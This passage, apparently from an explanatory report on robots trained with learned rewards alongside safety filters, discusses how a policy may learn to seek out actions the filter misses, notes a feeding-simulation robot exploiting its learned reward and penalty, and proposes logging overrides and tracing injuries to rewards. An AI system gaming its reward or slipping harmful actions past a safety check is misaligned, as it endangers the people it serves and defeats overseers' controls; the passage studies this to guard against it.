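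This calculation may be too optimistic because it assumes that the filter's misses are random. A policy trained with the filter on earns more learned reward whenever an action of a kind the filter normally blocks gets through, so it may learn to seek out the actions the filter misses. Similarly, the robot in the feeding simulations seems to have exploited a learned penalty for unfamiliar behaviour as well as the learned reward.

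A designer can save the actions that the safety filter blocks and show them to people in simulation. The robot could also treat every override as a preference for the replacement action, but then any mistake in the filter would become part of the learned reward. It seems better to store overrides separately and treat a rise in their frequency as a warning that the reward favors actions the filter blocks.

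### Tracing an injury to a reward

None of these experiments shows whether a learned reward has injured anyone in ordinary use. An accident report could show this only if investigators could check whether the reward scored the harmful motion above a safer one. They would need the reward function and the robot's records of where everything in the scene was, which actions the policy proposed, and which of them the filter changed.

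A report that a robot arm struck or crushed someone does not establish that a learned reward was at fault, since many industrial arms follow fixed programs with no learned reward. When a robot has both a learned reward and a safety filter, an injury may occur because the reward favoured the harmful motion and the filter failed to block it. In that case, repairing only the filter would leave the robot still generating the same motion.
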